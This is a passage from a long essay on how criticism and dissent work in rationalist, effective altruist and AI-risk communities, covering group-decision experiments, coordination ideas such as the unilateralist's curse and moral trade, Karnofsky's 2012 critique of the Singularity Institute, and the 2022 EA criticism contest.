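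This seems like much better advice for AI safety. A funder could pay a few people to continue with an unfashionable approach and ask them to publish everything, including their failures. Secrecy would also make it easier to mislead people. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a related model in which some participants push a conclusion regardless of the evidence, and the group does better when its members talk more.

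The evidence for the best-known historical example of harm from too much sharing has also weakened. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. Philosophers blamed the wide acceptance of his study for delaying the discovery of the bacterium that causes most ulcers by some thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory. They suspect that other examples will be hard to find.

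### Sincere critics and assigned ones

The people in these models weigh evidence perfectly once they have it. Real people often don't look for evidence, and a critic can make them look. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has spent much of her career studying whether the critic has to believe the criticism for this to work.

In an experiment that began in 1998, Nemeth and three graduate students seated people in groups of four, separated by partitions, and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each participant had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone began below $150,000. The messages they received from the other members were scripted. In some groups, all the other members appeared to agree with the participant, and in others, one argued for a high award. This dissenter always made the same arguments,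 but some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view as a role.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. As Nemeth describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), those who faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for their original view.

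Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate who more closely resembled a sincere dissenter would be as effective as one. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. In one version, the devil's advocate believed the assigned position and everyone knew it, so the only difference from sincere dissent was that the advocate had been asked to argue it. Participants still proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

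Each participant in these experiments was alone with a script, which is very different from a meeting. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied real discussions in which 135 groups of three students each chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. The researchers divided the facts so that every member knew all of each weaker candidate's good points but only two of the bad ones. Most people therefore began with the wrong favourite, and a group could find the best pilot only by pooling what its members knew.

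When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the best pilot. When members disagreed but all had wrong favourites, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose the best pilot. That rose to 26 of 42 (62%) when one member favoured the best pilot from the start. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group stated their preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts.

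Nemeth holds that dissent improves thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, and this experiment gives her only modest support. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant, and in a similar 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, divided groups did no better than united ones. A dissenter who was right helped far more. An organisation that wants good decisions should therefore care about who its critics are and what they know, as well as whether it has any.

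Other experiments have partly confirmed the difference between sincere and assigned critics. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied decisions by 201 employees and managers and found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only evidence that supported their side. But in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep funding a losing choice when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Earlier reviews, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite in the pilot study, also concluded that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, perhaps by giving the discussion some structure.

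An assigned critic can help, especially in a group that already disagrees, but is a poor substitute for someone who believes the criticism. The critic's effort may also matter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment company whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing the case against buying it and then answer questions about it. She says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent". Red teams in AI safety could use this method, since someone who spends a week building a case will sometimes come to believe it.

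### When open conflict does harm

Researchers who study teams at work usually separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* notes that in the earliest meta-analysis, published in 2003, teams with more task conflict did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.23. Many researchers had expected task conflict to improve performance.

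de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found no strong link in either direction. Task conflict looked more helpful in studies where it seldom went along with personal friction, in top management teams, and where researchers measured financial results or the quality of decisions instead of performance overall. That fits the experiments fairly well, because a quarrel can improve a decision and still leave people less willing to carry it out.

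Unequal power may make relationship conflict, or personal friction, more likely. *Why and how power disparity harm team performance* reports that teams with larger differences in power had more relationship conflict (a correlation of 0.23). Relationship conflict was associated with worse performance (−0.31), and task conflict with slightly better performance (0.13). These correlations are modest and don't establish causation, since poor performance could also cause conflict.

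The distinction is hard to keep in communities where a colleague may also be a housemate or a former partner. For example, a researcher who takes Hendrycks's remark about interpretability as an insult may ignore whatever is useful in it.

### Which conditions these communities meet

Disagreement is most useful when people have formed their views independently, critics mean what they say, everyone wants the same result and someone can act on the answer. The rationalist, EA and AI-risk communities do best on sincerity. Their critics mostly volunteer, and many will defend a point through dozens of comments. EA's 2022 criticism contest paid people to object, but entrants could choose objections they believed. The communities' weakness is that some people don't share their views. Some keep quiet for fear of losing funding, and others, as on Yudkowsky's mailing lists, never mention that they agree.

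These communities do much worse on independence. Many members have read the same essays, applied to the same funders, and heard one another's conclusions before reaching their own. People who come from machine learning, government or AI ethics bring evidence from outside these communities, so they are worth listening to even when they have thought less about extinction.

The communities share only a very general goal. In principle, a member of PauseAI and an employee of Anthropic could each be glad to learn of a mistake, but PauseAI wants Anthropic to stop building its main product. By contrast, the students choosing a pilot had nothing to lose by changing their minds, and all of them could win a prize if the group chose correctly.

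The students also had to reach a decision before they left, whereas an argument on LessWrong may continue for weeks without anyone having to act on it. The doctoral student complained that by the sixth round of replies between an author and a commenter, the post usually stands and nobody reads the debate, while a journal's reviewers can block a paper. Criticism is more likely to have an effect inside an organisation, where a manager can cancel a project, or when a grant-maker reads it before deciding.

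### Whether to hire the "value-aligned"

Effective altruists call people value-aligned if they share the movement's philosophical commitments, and some EA organisations prefer to hire and trust such people. There is a reasonable case for this. A charity that hopes to prevent extinction may never find out whether its staff succeeded, whereas a shop can judge a manager by sales. An employee who cares about the charity's aim needs less supervision and is less likely to drift towards work that is merely prestigious or easy to measure.

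The doctoral student thought that EA had gone much too far in hiring people who shared its philosophy. Most of the student's friends were in EA, and the student put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. One of those friends, looking for a personal assistant for his boss, wanted someone who shared the boss's philosophy and never thought of looking for someone with twenty years' experience. Ordinary companies routinely hire people who have no philosophical wish to maximise profits, and it works out fine. The student also thought that fraud at FTX would probably not have happened if its senior officers had included experienced "grown-ups".

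The argument's premise is that when many people try as hard as you do to answer a question, their consensus is more likely to be right than you are. Many people have tried to work out how to hire staff, run organisations and check research, and they mostly favour experience and peer review. On this view, effective altruists should trust the conventional answer over their own community's, even if they can't explain why it is right. The student accepted that a small group might understand more than everyone else in philosophy, where careful reasoning can achieve a lot, but not in practical questions about how people behave.

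This is also an argument for deference, but to a larger group, and the cascade model is a reason to be careful with it. Nearly every academic discipline uses peer review, but that is weak evidence that it works if most of them copied it from other disciplines. The argument is stronger for hiring, because companies that choose staff badly tend to lose money and close, so the customs that survive have been tested to some extent. Charities face much less of this pressure, whether they hire for experience or for philosophy. Experienced staff can also commit fraud, as executives at Enron did.

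Commenters also challenged the student's evidence that the community neglects academic work. The student had cited their own paper, published at a leading conference on AI theory, which proves that a certain kind of AI agent would not aim to kill everyone. The forum post about it had attracted 22 upvotes and one comment. A reader who liked the paper replied that the proof depended on strong assumptions, and that a result as general as the student's summary suggested would have received far more attention. The student disputed part of this. Peer reviewers can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but that doesn't settle whether the assumptions matter for real AI systems.

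Employers would resolve much of the dispute by separating a candidate's aims from their beliefs. Someone can strongly want to prevent a catastrophe and still think that the organisation's forecast is wrong or its favourite research useless, and the experiments suggest that such a person is valuable to a group. An interviewer who asks whether candidates have read the right essays or know the right people will tend to reject that person. For jobs such as accounting, law and office management, where outsiders have long known what good work looks like, employers have little reason to ask about philosophy.

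## Arguments for cooperating beyond one's own judgement

People in these communities usually decide what to do by choosing the option they think would do the most good. Several writers in or near effective altruism think this goes wrong when other people are trying to do good too. They want everyone to keep thinking independently, but argue that even your own careful conclusion may be a poor guide to how to treat colleagues, which job to take, or whether to act alone.

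### Considerateness

In *Considering Considerateness* (2017), Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt ask how much courtesy people owe one another when working on a problem as large as global poverty. They define considerateness as paying notable attention to how others would like to be treated. This includes honesty as well as friendliness, because people seldom want to be misled.

The argument is based on the indirect effects of how people treat one another. A friendly word does little more directly than lift someone's mood, so a person who looked only at direct effects might not bother with it, or might hide a charity's failures from a donor to raise more money. But such behaviour also changes your reputation, and therefore how much others will help you later, as well as how far people trust one another in general. Where trust is low, people spend money on locks and alarms and avoid agreements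 that they can't check.

The authors think people often overlook the last premise, that these effects grow in a close community. Colleagues remember how you behaved, and you can't easily find new ones. If you weaken trust among them, you slow down work you care about. Outsiders also judge a group by its members, and a well-known group can influence habits in the wider society. The authors tentatively conclude that effective altruists should be much more considerate than ordinary morality requires. They also give a reason particular to EA. Many people picture utilitarians as callous rule-breakers, so bad behaviour by effective altruists could discredit the idea of judging good works by their results.

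The definition doesn't settle whose wishes matter more when people want different things. For example, a charity's director may want critics to keep quiet while its donors want to hear them. A commenter on *Considering Considerateness* worried about "weaponised requests for niceness", in which people attack others harshly over small mistakes, or loudly threaten to leave the community unless they get their way. The premise about reputation is also a problem, because if a group's good name is so valuable, its members have a reason to hide its failings.

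Schubert and colleagues partly answer this by asking effective altruists to be much more honest than ordinary morality demands, even volunteering the best arguments against their own views. They allow people to be less friendly to someone who behaves badly, but not less honest. This seems right, though it means that being considerate will often require giving people criticism they dislike.

Another commenter pointed out that if considerate people never bother busy experts, the experts will hear only from inconsiderate ones. Likewise, if leaders' polite colleagues all keep quiet, the leaders will hear criticism only from rude people and may dismiss it for that reason. Nobody in this debate has measured the indirect effects. 80,000 Hours cites the psychologist Adam Grant's finding that the most successful people in many organisations help others without keeping track of favours, but Grant also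 found that some helpers do badly because others exploit them.

### A portfolio of people and money

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* criticises what it calls single-player thinking, in which you treat everyone else's plans as fixed and look for the best thing that nobody is doing. This works well when other people won't react to your choice. In a community where they will, 80,000 Hours recommends a portfolio approach, which means listing the best opportunities open to the whole group, working out who should ideally take each one, and making the choice that moves the group closest to that arrangement.

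Suppose a charity needs one researcher and one operations manager, and a second person in either job would add nothing. Ana and Ben would produce these amounts of good:

| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she is at her best in research. But if she does research and Ben does operations, their total is 10 + 2 = 12, and if they swap, it is 8 + 6 = 14. The swap lowers Ana's score by 2 and raises Ben's by 4. Economists say that Ana has a comparative advantage in operations, because she gives up less than Ben would by doing it.

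80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* describes how, in the organisation's early days, Benjamin Todd and a colleague named Matt were each deciding whether to run it or to earn money elsewhere to help fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt would earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though he might have done more good by earning if Matt had not been there.

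The argument requires a limited number of jobs, people who respond to one another's choices, and rough agreement about what is worth doing. For example, if Ben will take the operations job whatever Ana does, she should do research. The table also leaves out any conditions Ana might set for joining, such as a say in the charity's strategy before she gives up the work she prefers.

*Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, by someone who hired staff for the Centre for Effective Altruism, raises a more practical objection. Ana can work out her comparative advantage only if she knows what Ben would produce in both jobs, and most applicants have never met Ben. Some applicants told the author that they should stay in their current jobs because nobody in the world was better at running their employer's obscure database. They had considered their own skills but not what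 other employers needed, which might have been an adequate graphic designer. The author found that the theory misled people more often than it helped them, and advised them to apply and let the employer compare candidates.

That is sensible, but it hands the judgement to employers and funders, whose mistakes then affect everybody. The numbers in the table are someone's opinions, and if Ana thinks the charity's research programme is useless, she won't agree that sending Ben there adds 6. 80,000 Hours recognises some of this danger, noting that Coefficient Giving, its own largest funder as of 2023, provides most of the money given in the name of effective altruism, and it would like more variety. It also thinks a community should spread its people out even if everyone agrees on the top priority, because each extra person in a field tends to add less than the one before. It guesses that roughly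 40% should work on the most effective problem, with 15% spread across neglected ones that might turn out to matter more.

### Who gets the credit

Effective altruists often measure what someone achieved by comparing the world as it is with the world as it would have been without that person. This measure, called counterfactual impact, stops people from taking credit for things that would have happened anyway, but it can mislead people who are coordinating.

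Suppose you take a job worth 10 that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken. If that candidate goes to a job worth 7 instead, you have added 7, though on a simple counterfactual view you would have added nothing. You can then compare that 7 with what you could do elsewhere. 80,000 Hours thinks that people in the community often forget resources freed up in this way, such as the other candidate's time. They are valuable only if you approve of how the other person will use them. In *Counterfactual Trust*, jefftk observes that giving to a charity may free up other donors' money, which is fine if they share your values and might be pretty bad if they don't.

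Groups that work together can also claim more credit in total than they earned. In an example from 80,000 Hours, the charity evaluator GiveWell does research and another group, The Life You Can Save, publicises it. Together they raise $10 for good causes, and neither could have raised anything alone. Each can truthfully say that it was responsible for all $10, and each can persuade a donor to cover its $6 of costs. The donors have then spent $12 to raise $10. 80,000 Hours suggests judging the two groups as one whenever this might happen. If GiveWell has already finished its research, however, a donor should be willing to pay up to $10 for the publicity, because the money for the research is already spent.

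Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposes dividing credit by Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R each need $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P would have failed if either had not contributed. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of only 10. Donors who each maximise their counterfactual impact will therefore fund P and produce 15 units in total, although funding Q and R would have produced 20.

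The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It is the average amount a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. In project P, whoever joins first adds 0 and whoever joins second adds 15, so Alice and Bob get 7.5 each. Each would get 10 for funding Q or R instead, so they make the better choice. Shapley values always add up to the total produced. Under them, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for inventing calculus, although each had zero counterfactual impact because the other would have invented it anyway.

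But following the Shapley value can lead to bad choices once somebody has committed. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice can complete P and produce 15, or fund Q, produce 10 and waste Bob's money. She should complete P, but her Shapley value is still higher for Q. Shares also depend on how you count the contributors. An organisation that splits into two teams, both necessary, gets two shares where it used to get one. It seems best to use counterfactuals when other people's choices are fixed, and to plan as a group when they aren't. Neither method can measure how much a critic contributed by stopping a bad project unless someone can estimate what the project would have done.

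### Trading with people who have different values

The portfolio approach works best when people agree about what is good. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) asks what they can do when they disagree. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

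The parties can even be opponents. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights group and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control group, their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could agree to both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each believes that their own side spends money twice as well. Each would then compare a net gain of $500 for their own side with $2,000 for Oxfam. Both should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

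The argument for compromise assumes that people care about different things to different degrees, that each can do something the other values while giving up little, and that each will keep the bargain. Vinding (2020) adds in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that people who share values but disagree about facts need such compromises just as much. This second case is closer to the situation in AI risk. A supporter of PauseAI and a supporter of Anthropic who were about to fund opposing campaigns could instead both pay for independent tests of AI models, if both thought the tests useful.

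Trust is the main difficulty. Victoria needs to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts can help with donations, and so can a deposit that a cheat would lose. She also needs to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. No contract can guarantee that, and Paul may not know himself. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people of known good character. The law can also be an obstacle. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to one of America's two main parties against donations to the other and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about campaign-finance rules.

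Threats are harder to deal with. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Victoria's money bought a real improvement because Paul was eating meat for convenience, whereas this man would be creating the harm in order to be paid to end it. Ord thinks that this can't make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed that the offers did more harm than good. But buyers might not stop, because each gets the full benefit of their own deal while the threats it encourages harm everyone else.

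Threats and honest statements can also look the same. A researcher who says "I'll resign unless this changes" may be describing what they would do anyway, or may be bluffing to get their way. An employer should take the honest statement seriously and would be unwise to reward the bluff, but telling them apart takes the same counterfactual trust that Victoria needed. A fair deal between two parties also doesn't guarantee a good result for anyone else. If two organisations agree to stop criticising each other, both may be pleased, but the agreement will leave their donors less informed.

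### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for someone to take a harmful step when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate it with the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done so and hadn't, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

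In their model, everyone wants the best for the world but estimates the value of an act with some random error. Suppose the act is really worth −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person who acts whenever their estimate is above zero will act if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The probability that all five people hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. With ten people, this rises to 82%. This can happen without anyone being selfish or biased, because the act goes ahead if even the most optimistic person alone chooses it.

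Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to be less willing to act alone. They can first share their evidence and reasoning. If that is impossible, or they still disagree, each can adjust their estimate by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. When acts are as likely to be good as bad and people's estimates are fairly noisy, the best rule for a group of four is for each member to act only if they estimate the act's value to be above 1. The group will then take an act worth −1 about 9% of the time, instead of the 50% that would result if members acted on any positive estimate, and will still take an act worth +1 about 94% of the time.

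The third remedy is to keep your opinion but let the group decide what to do, or in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow an existing law or custom, or take a majority vote. If the five in the example vote, a majority supports the harmful act only about 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back down to 16%. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

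The best objection is that the world already discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several such pressures, including loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, lost funding and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. Adding a principle of conformity could make this worse. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it is "not at all clear" that the principle would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that we may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others. They also say that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance, by offsetting too much deference.

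Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, clarifies where the principle applies. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse is most serious where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. Armstrong puts future AI in all three groups. That supports caution about releasing a dangerous AI model, but not the same caution about every blog post by someone who worries about AI.

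### Publishing a damaging criticism

Suppose five former employees of a charity have all seen evidence that it is badly run. The problems are in fact minor and already being fixed, and publishing the evidence would do more harm than good, for a net value of −1. If each decides alone, at least one publishes 58% of the time. They would do better to compare their judgements first and ask why nobody else has published.

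They might instead agree that nobody will publish if any of them objects. Now suppose the problems are serious and publishing is worth +1, because donors would stop paying for a failing project. Each person wrongly objects 16% of the time, so at least one of the five blocks publication 58% of the time. The veto produces the same rate of error in the other direction. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss such cases, including the United Nations Security Council veto. In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) applied the point to publishing, after coming to suspect that some people invoked the curse to protect an interest group's power. If any one of several pre-readers can stop a post, the most worried reader decides for everyone. The same is true of a joint public statement that every signatory must approve.

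A majority vote would cut the chance of error to about 3% in both cases. 80,000 Hours recommends going with the median view on risky actions, which amounts to a majority vote here. But it also recommends avoiding anything that "a significant number" of others think harmful, which is a stricter rule. If two objectors out of five count as a significant number, the group will block the useful criticism 18% of the time.

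The value of a vote depends on who gets to vote. The former employees may want to protect friends at the charity, and the donors who would benefit from the truth have no vote because they don't know there is anything to vote on. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone whom an act would affect, which might have justified Ellsberg, but don't settle the question. Davis suggests that readers' votes on a published post could be an adequate check if the penalty for an unpopular post is enough to prevent the harm. A commenter replied that votes can't easily undo some harms, such as revealing someone's home address, though people do learn from the scores on one another's posts.

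People who keep quiet don't necessarily oppose publishing. If the other four have studied the evidence and think publishing would do harm, the fifth has a good reason to hold back. But if they are silent because they depend on the charity's main funder, or because each wrongly thinks the others are content, their silence is weak evidence about whether publishing would be useful. The calculation also assumes that the five people's errors are independent. If all five rely entirely on the same report, they will all reach the same judgement, so the risk of a harmful publication falls from 58% to 16%, and voting wouldn't lower it further.

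Criticism is also easier to correct than a rabbit infestation, because its target can reply and readers can change their minds. It is not fully reversible, since some people will hear a false accusation but never the correction. But publishing a criticism gives other people evidence, which Bostrom and colleagues recommend as their first remedy. A critic who is unsure about demanding a director's resignation can still publish the accounts, subject to the usual norms for publishing accusations, and leave the decision to others.

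### Whether people want the same thing, and can tell who is cooperating

80,000 Hours calls effective altruism a "shared aims" community, at least to some degree. If you and a colleague want the same result, you can help them without expecting anything back, because their success achieves what you want too. The portfolio approach depends heavily on shared aims, and so does the unilateralist's curse, which treats disagreement as honest error. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* doubted that Ellsberg's case fitted the model, since many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Moral trade requires much less agreement about aims, and even selfish people have reason to be considerate to someone they will meet again.

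The communities have enough in common for some of this cooperation to work. People who disagree about nearly everything else can still benefit from better research on which problems matter most. But when a safety researcher joins Anthropic, one colleague may think the researcher is filling the most important gap in the communities' work, while another thinks the researcher is speeding up a catastrophe. Asking these colleagues to coordinate as one team assumes an answer to whether such work helps or harms, which is what they disagree about.

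People who cooperate also need to know who else is cooperating. The standard evidence comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1980 invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move. 80,000 Hours concludes that people should be nice but stop helping those who repeatedly take advantage. For minor offences it suggests doubling the penalty each time, so someone might lose help for one month, then two, then four.

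Axelrod's programs could see exactly what their opponents had done, which people usually can't. 80,000 Hours warned in 2017 that a major scandal was perhaps the most likely cause of a serious setback for effective altruism. Before FTX collapsed in 2022, many effective altruists had trusted its founder as one of their own. Gossip is a poor substitute for direct evidence, because it can start an information cascade, in which people adopt an opinion because others hold it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to ask for the reasons behind others' opinions of a person, and to be more willing to share a serious concern if that person has a lot of power.

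Public criticism is especially easy to misread. The critic may mean it as a service to the common project, while the organisation sees an attack and stops sharing information, which the critic then takes as proof of bad faith. Two programs playing tit for tat can similarly get stuck retaliating against each other after one of them defects. Later researchers found that it is sometimes better to retaliate only after two offences in a row, although this lets real cheats get away with more. An organisation that answers the first harsh post as if it were sincere risks little and may find out whether the critic wants an answer.

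## What invited criticism has changed

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. People had been asking him whether they should donate to the institute. He explained his doubts in a very long post on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters spent their time, and he wanted an answer. It became the site's most upvoted post up to then.

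Rationalists and effective altruists often say they welcome criticism, and the upvotes it receives are some evidence that they do. But critics usually want something to change, and an upvote doesn't commit anyone to making the change. Karnofsky's post, a prize contest in 2022 and an anonymous essay in 2023 give a better idea of what happens after criticism has been well received.

### A critic who changed his mind

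The institute hoped to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a very powerful AI whose goals match human values. Karnofsky thought such a system would be extremely dangerous even if its designers chose the goals with great care. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and shows it to you, but you do the driving. He contrasted tools with agents, which carry out their own plans, and saw no good reason to assume that powerful AI would be an agent.

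Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. In his view, it had few achievements and few endorsements from experts, and its staff seemed to overrate their own abilities and resist any measurable test of their views. He also rejected an argument he often heard from supporters, that the institute's goal mattered so much that even a minute chance of success made it the best charity. The institute rejected that argument too.

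He hoped for one of three results. Someone might persuade him that he was wrong, in which case he would probably try to raise money for the institute. The institute might accept his objections and improve. Or its supporters might accept them and give their money to something better.

Luke Muehlhauser, the new executive director, conceded much of the criticism of the institute's management. He said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky said the recent improvements could not have happened without more money, but Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, listing changes that had cost very little. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he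 hoped would run it hadn't managed to either. One reader was astonished by the exchange and asked whether they were allowed to discuss these things publicly.

They conceded much less about the theory. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard for anyone, but thought that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky argued that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and of what their users want. Other readers added that a tool could be dangerous if people carried out its complicated plans without understanding them. A system administrator described how tools turn into agents at work. An administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act on the answer to save effort.

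Many of the institute's reforms began before Karnofsky published his post. One of the employees responsible for them had arrived in 2009, and two others, including Muehlhauser, in September 2011. The post may still have helped, since it led the institute to admit its failings in public and gave donors a list they could check later.

Karnofsky's own views changed a great deal, for reasons he gives in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). In 2012 he had assumed that if AI experts didn't endorse the institute's arguments, they must have strong objections, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI, he came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular objection to it. He had mistaken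 their silence for an opinion, as readers of Yudkowsky's mailing lists had done with other people's. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected such people to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, the criticisms that Karnofsky read seemed weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky says that he went from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. Among the lesser reasons, he lists that he thought MIRI had become better run and had dealt with some of his complaints, especially about its lack of focus. He had kept talking to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he met MIRI to discuss its strategy in 2013, together with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and again in 2014.

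Karnofsky's critique turned out about as well as a critique can. The institute admitted some faults and explained why it rejected his other objections, and he changed his mind in response to new evidence. But the institute had an unusually strong reason to listen, because donors followed his advice.

### Prizes for criticism

Ten years later, effective altruists offered to pay for criticism of their movement. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000 from a fund of $100,000. They said they might add another $100,000 for work that seemed likely to change the movement's course very significantly. Entrants could stay anonymous, didn't have to be effective altruists, and could conclude that the work they examined was right. The judges would mainly consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. They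 would also look for seven virtues, including novelty, focus and a constructive proposal.

The organisers received 341 entries and gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. Nobody won the extra $100,000. At least seven of the ten original judges worked for, or sat on the board of, an organisation in or close to the movement.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the contest's terms discouraged the criticism EA most needed. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he listed 21 assumptions he believed were built into the contest, including utilitarianism, the use of grant applications to distribute money, and the importance of EA's own reputation. He strongly disagreed with 13 of them. He thought the wording implied that entrants shouldn't question these assumptions, though no rule forbade it. For example, the organisers defined important issues as those that matter for "our ability to do the most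 good as a movement", which excludes the possibility that people would do more good outside it. A preference for constructive entries could put off anyone who had found a problem but not a solution. He wanted the judges to ask only whether an entry had changed their minds, and to treat the seven virtues as advice to entrants.

A sufficiently suspicious reader can find hints in almost any text. The announcement explicitly said that entries could point out a problem without solving it and didn't need to be good in every way. The judges gave Mowshowitz $1,000 for his essay, though many of them disagreed with his list.

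The results partly support his complaint. The largest prize, $25,000, went to Alex Bates, who rebuilt GiveWell's model of how much good its charities do and found that it neglected uncertainty. The judges weren't sure that any of GiveWell's recommendations should change. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of an influential forecast of AI progress, and Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to population ethics, the study of how our choices should take account of people who may never exist. One EA Forum user counted only four winners that criticised EA as a whole, and these shared $12,000, a tenth of the prize money.

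That strict count leaves out Gloor, whose essay challenges the utilitarian thinking at the top of Mowshowitz's list, and about ten entries on the work of particular organisations, including a review of $200 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform. One judge suggested an innocent reason why few winners offered deep criticism. Questioning a movement's foundations and deriving a practical recommendation both take a lot of work, so few entries did both. If that is right, any contest that rewards practical recommendations will favour narrow criticism, whatever its organisers intend.

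The clearest practical result came from an entry that won only $1,000, in which Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant checked GiveWell's analysis of deworming and argued that it should account for the benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that this would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants.

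Many of the other complaints were old. One judge read 170 entries and found that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011 (*What I learned from the criticism contest*). Perhaps effective altruists don't respond to critics, critics don't read what others have written, or there are only so many things to say about EA. The judge hoped to find out which by launching an "EA Bug Tracker", which would also keep valid criticisms in view.

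### The warning about FTX

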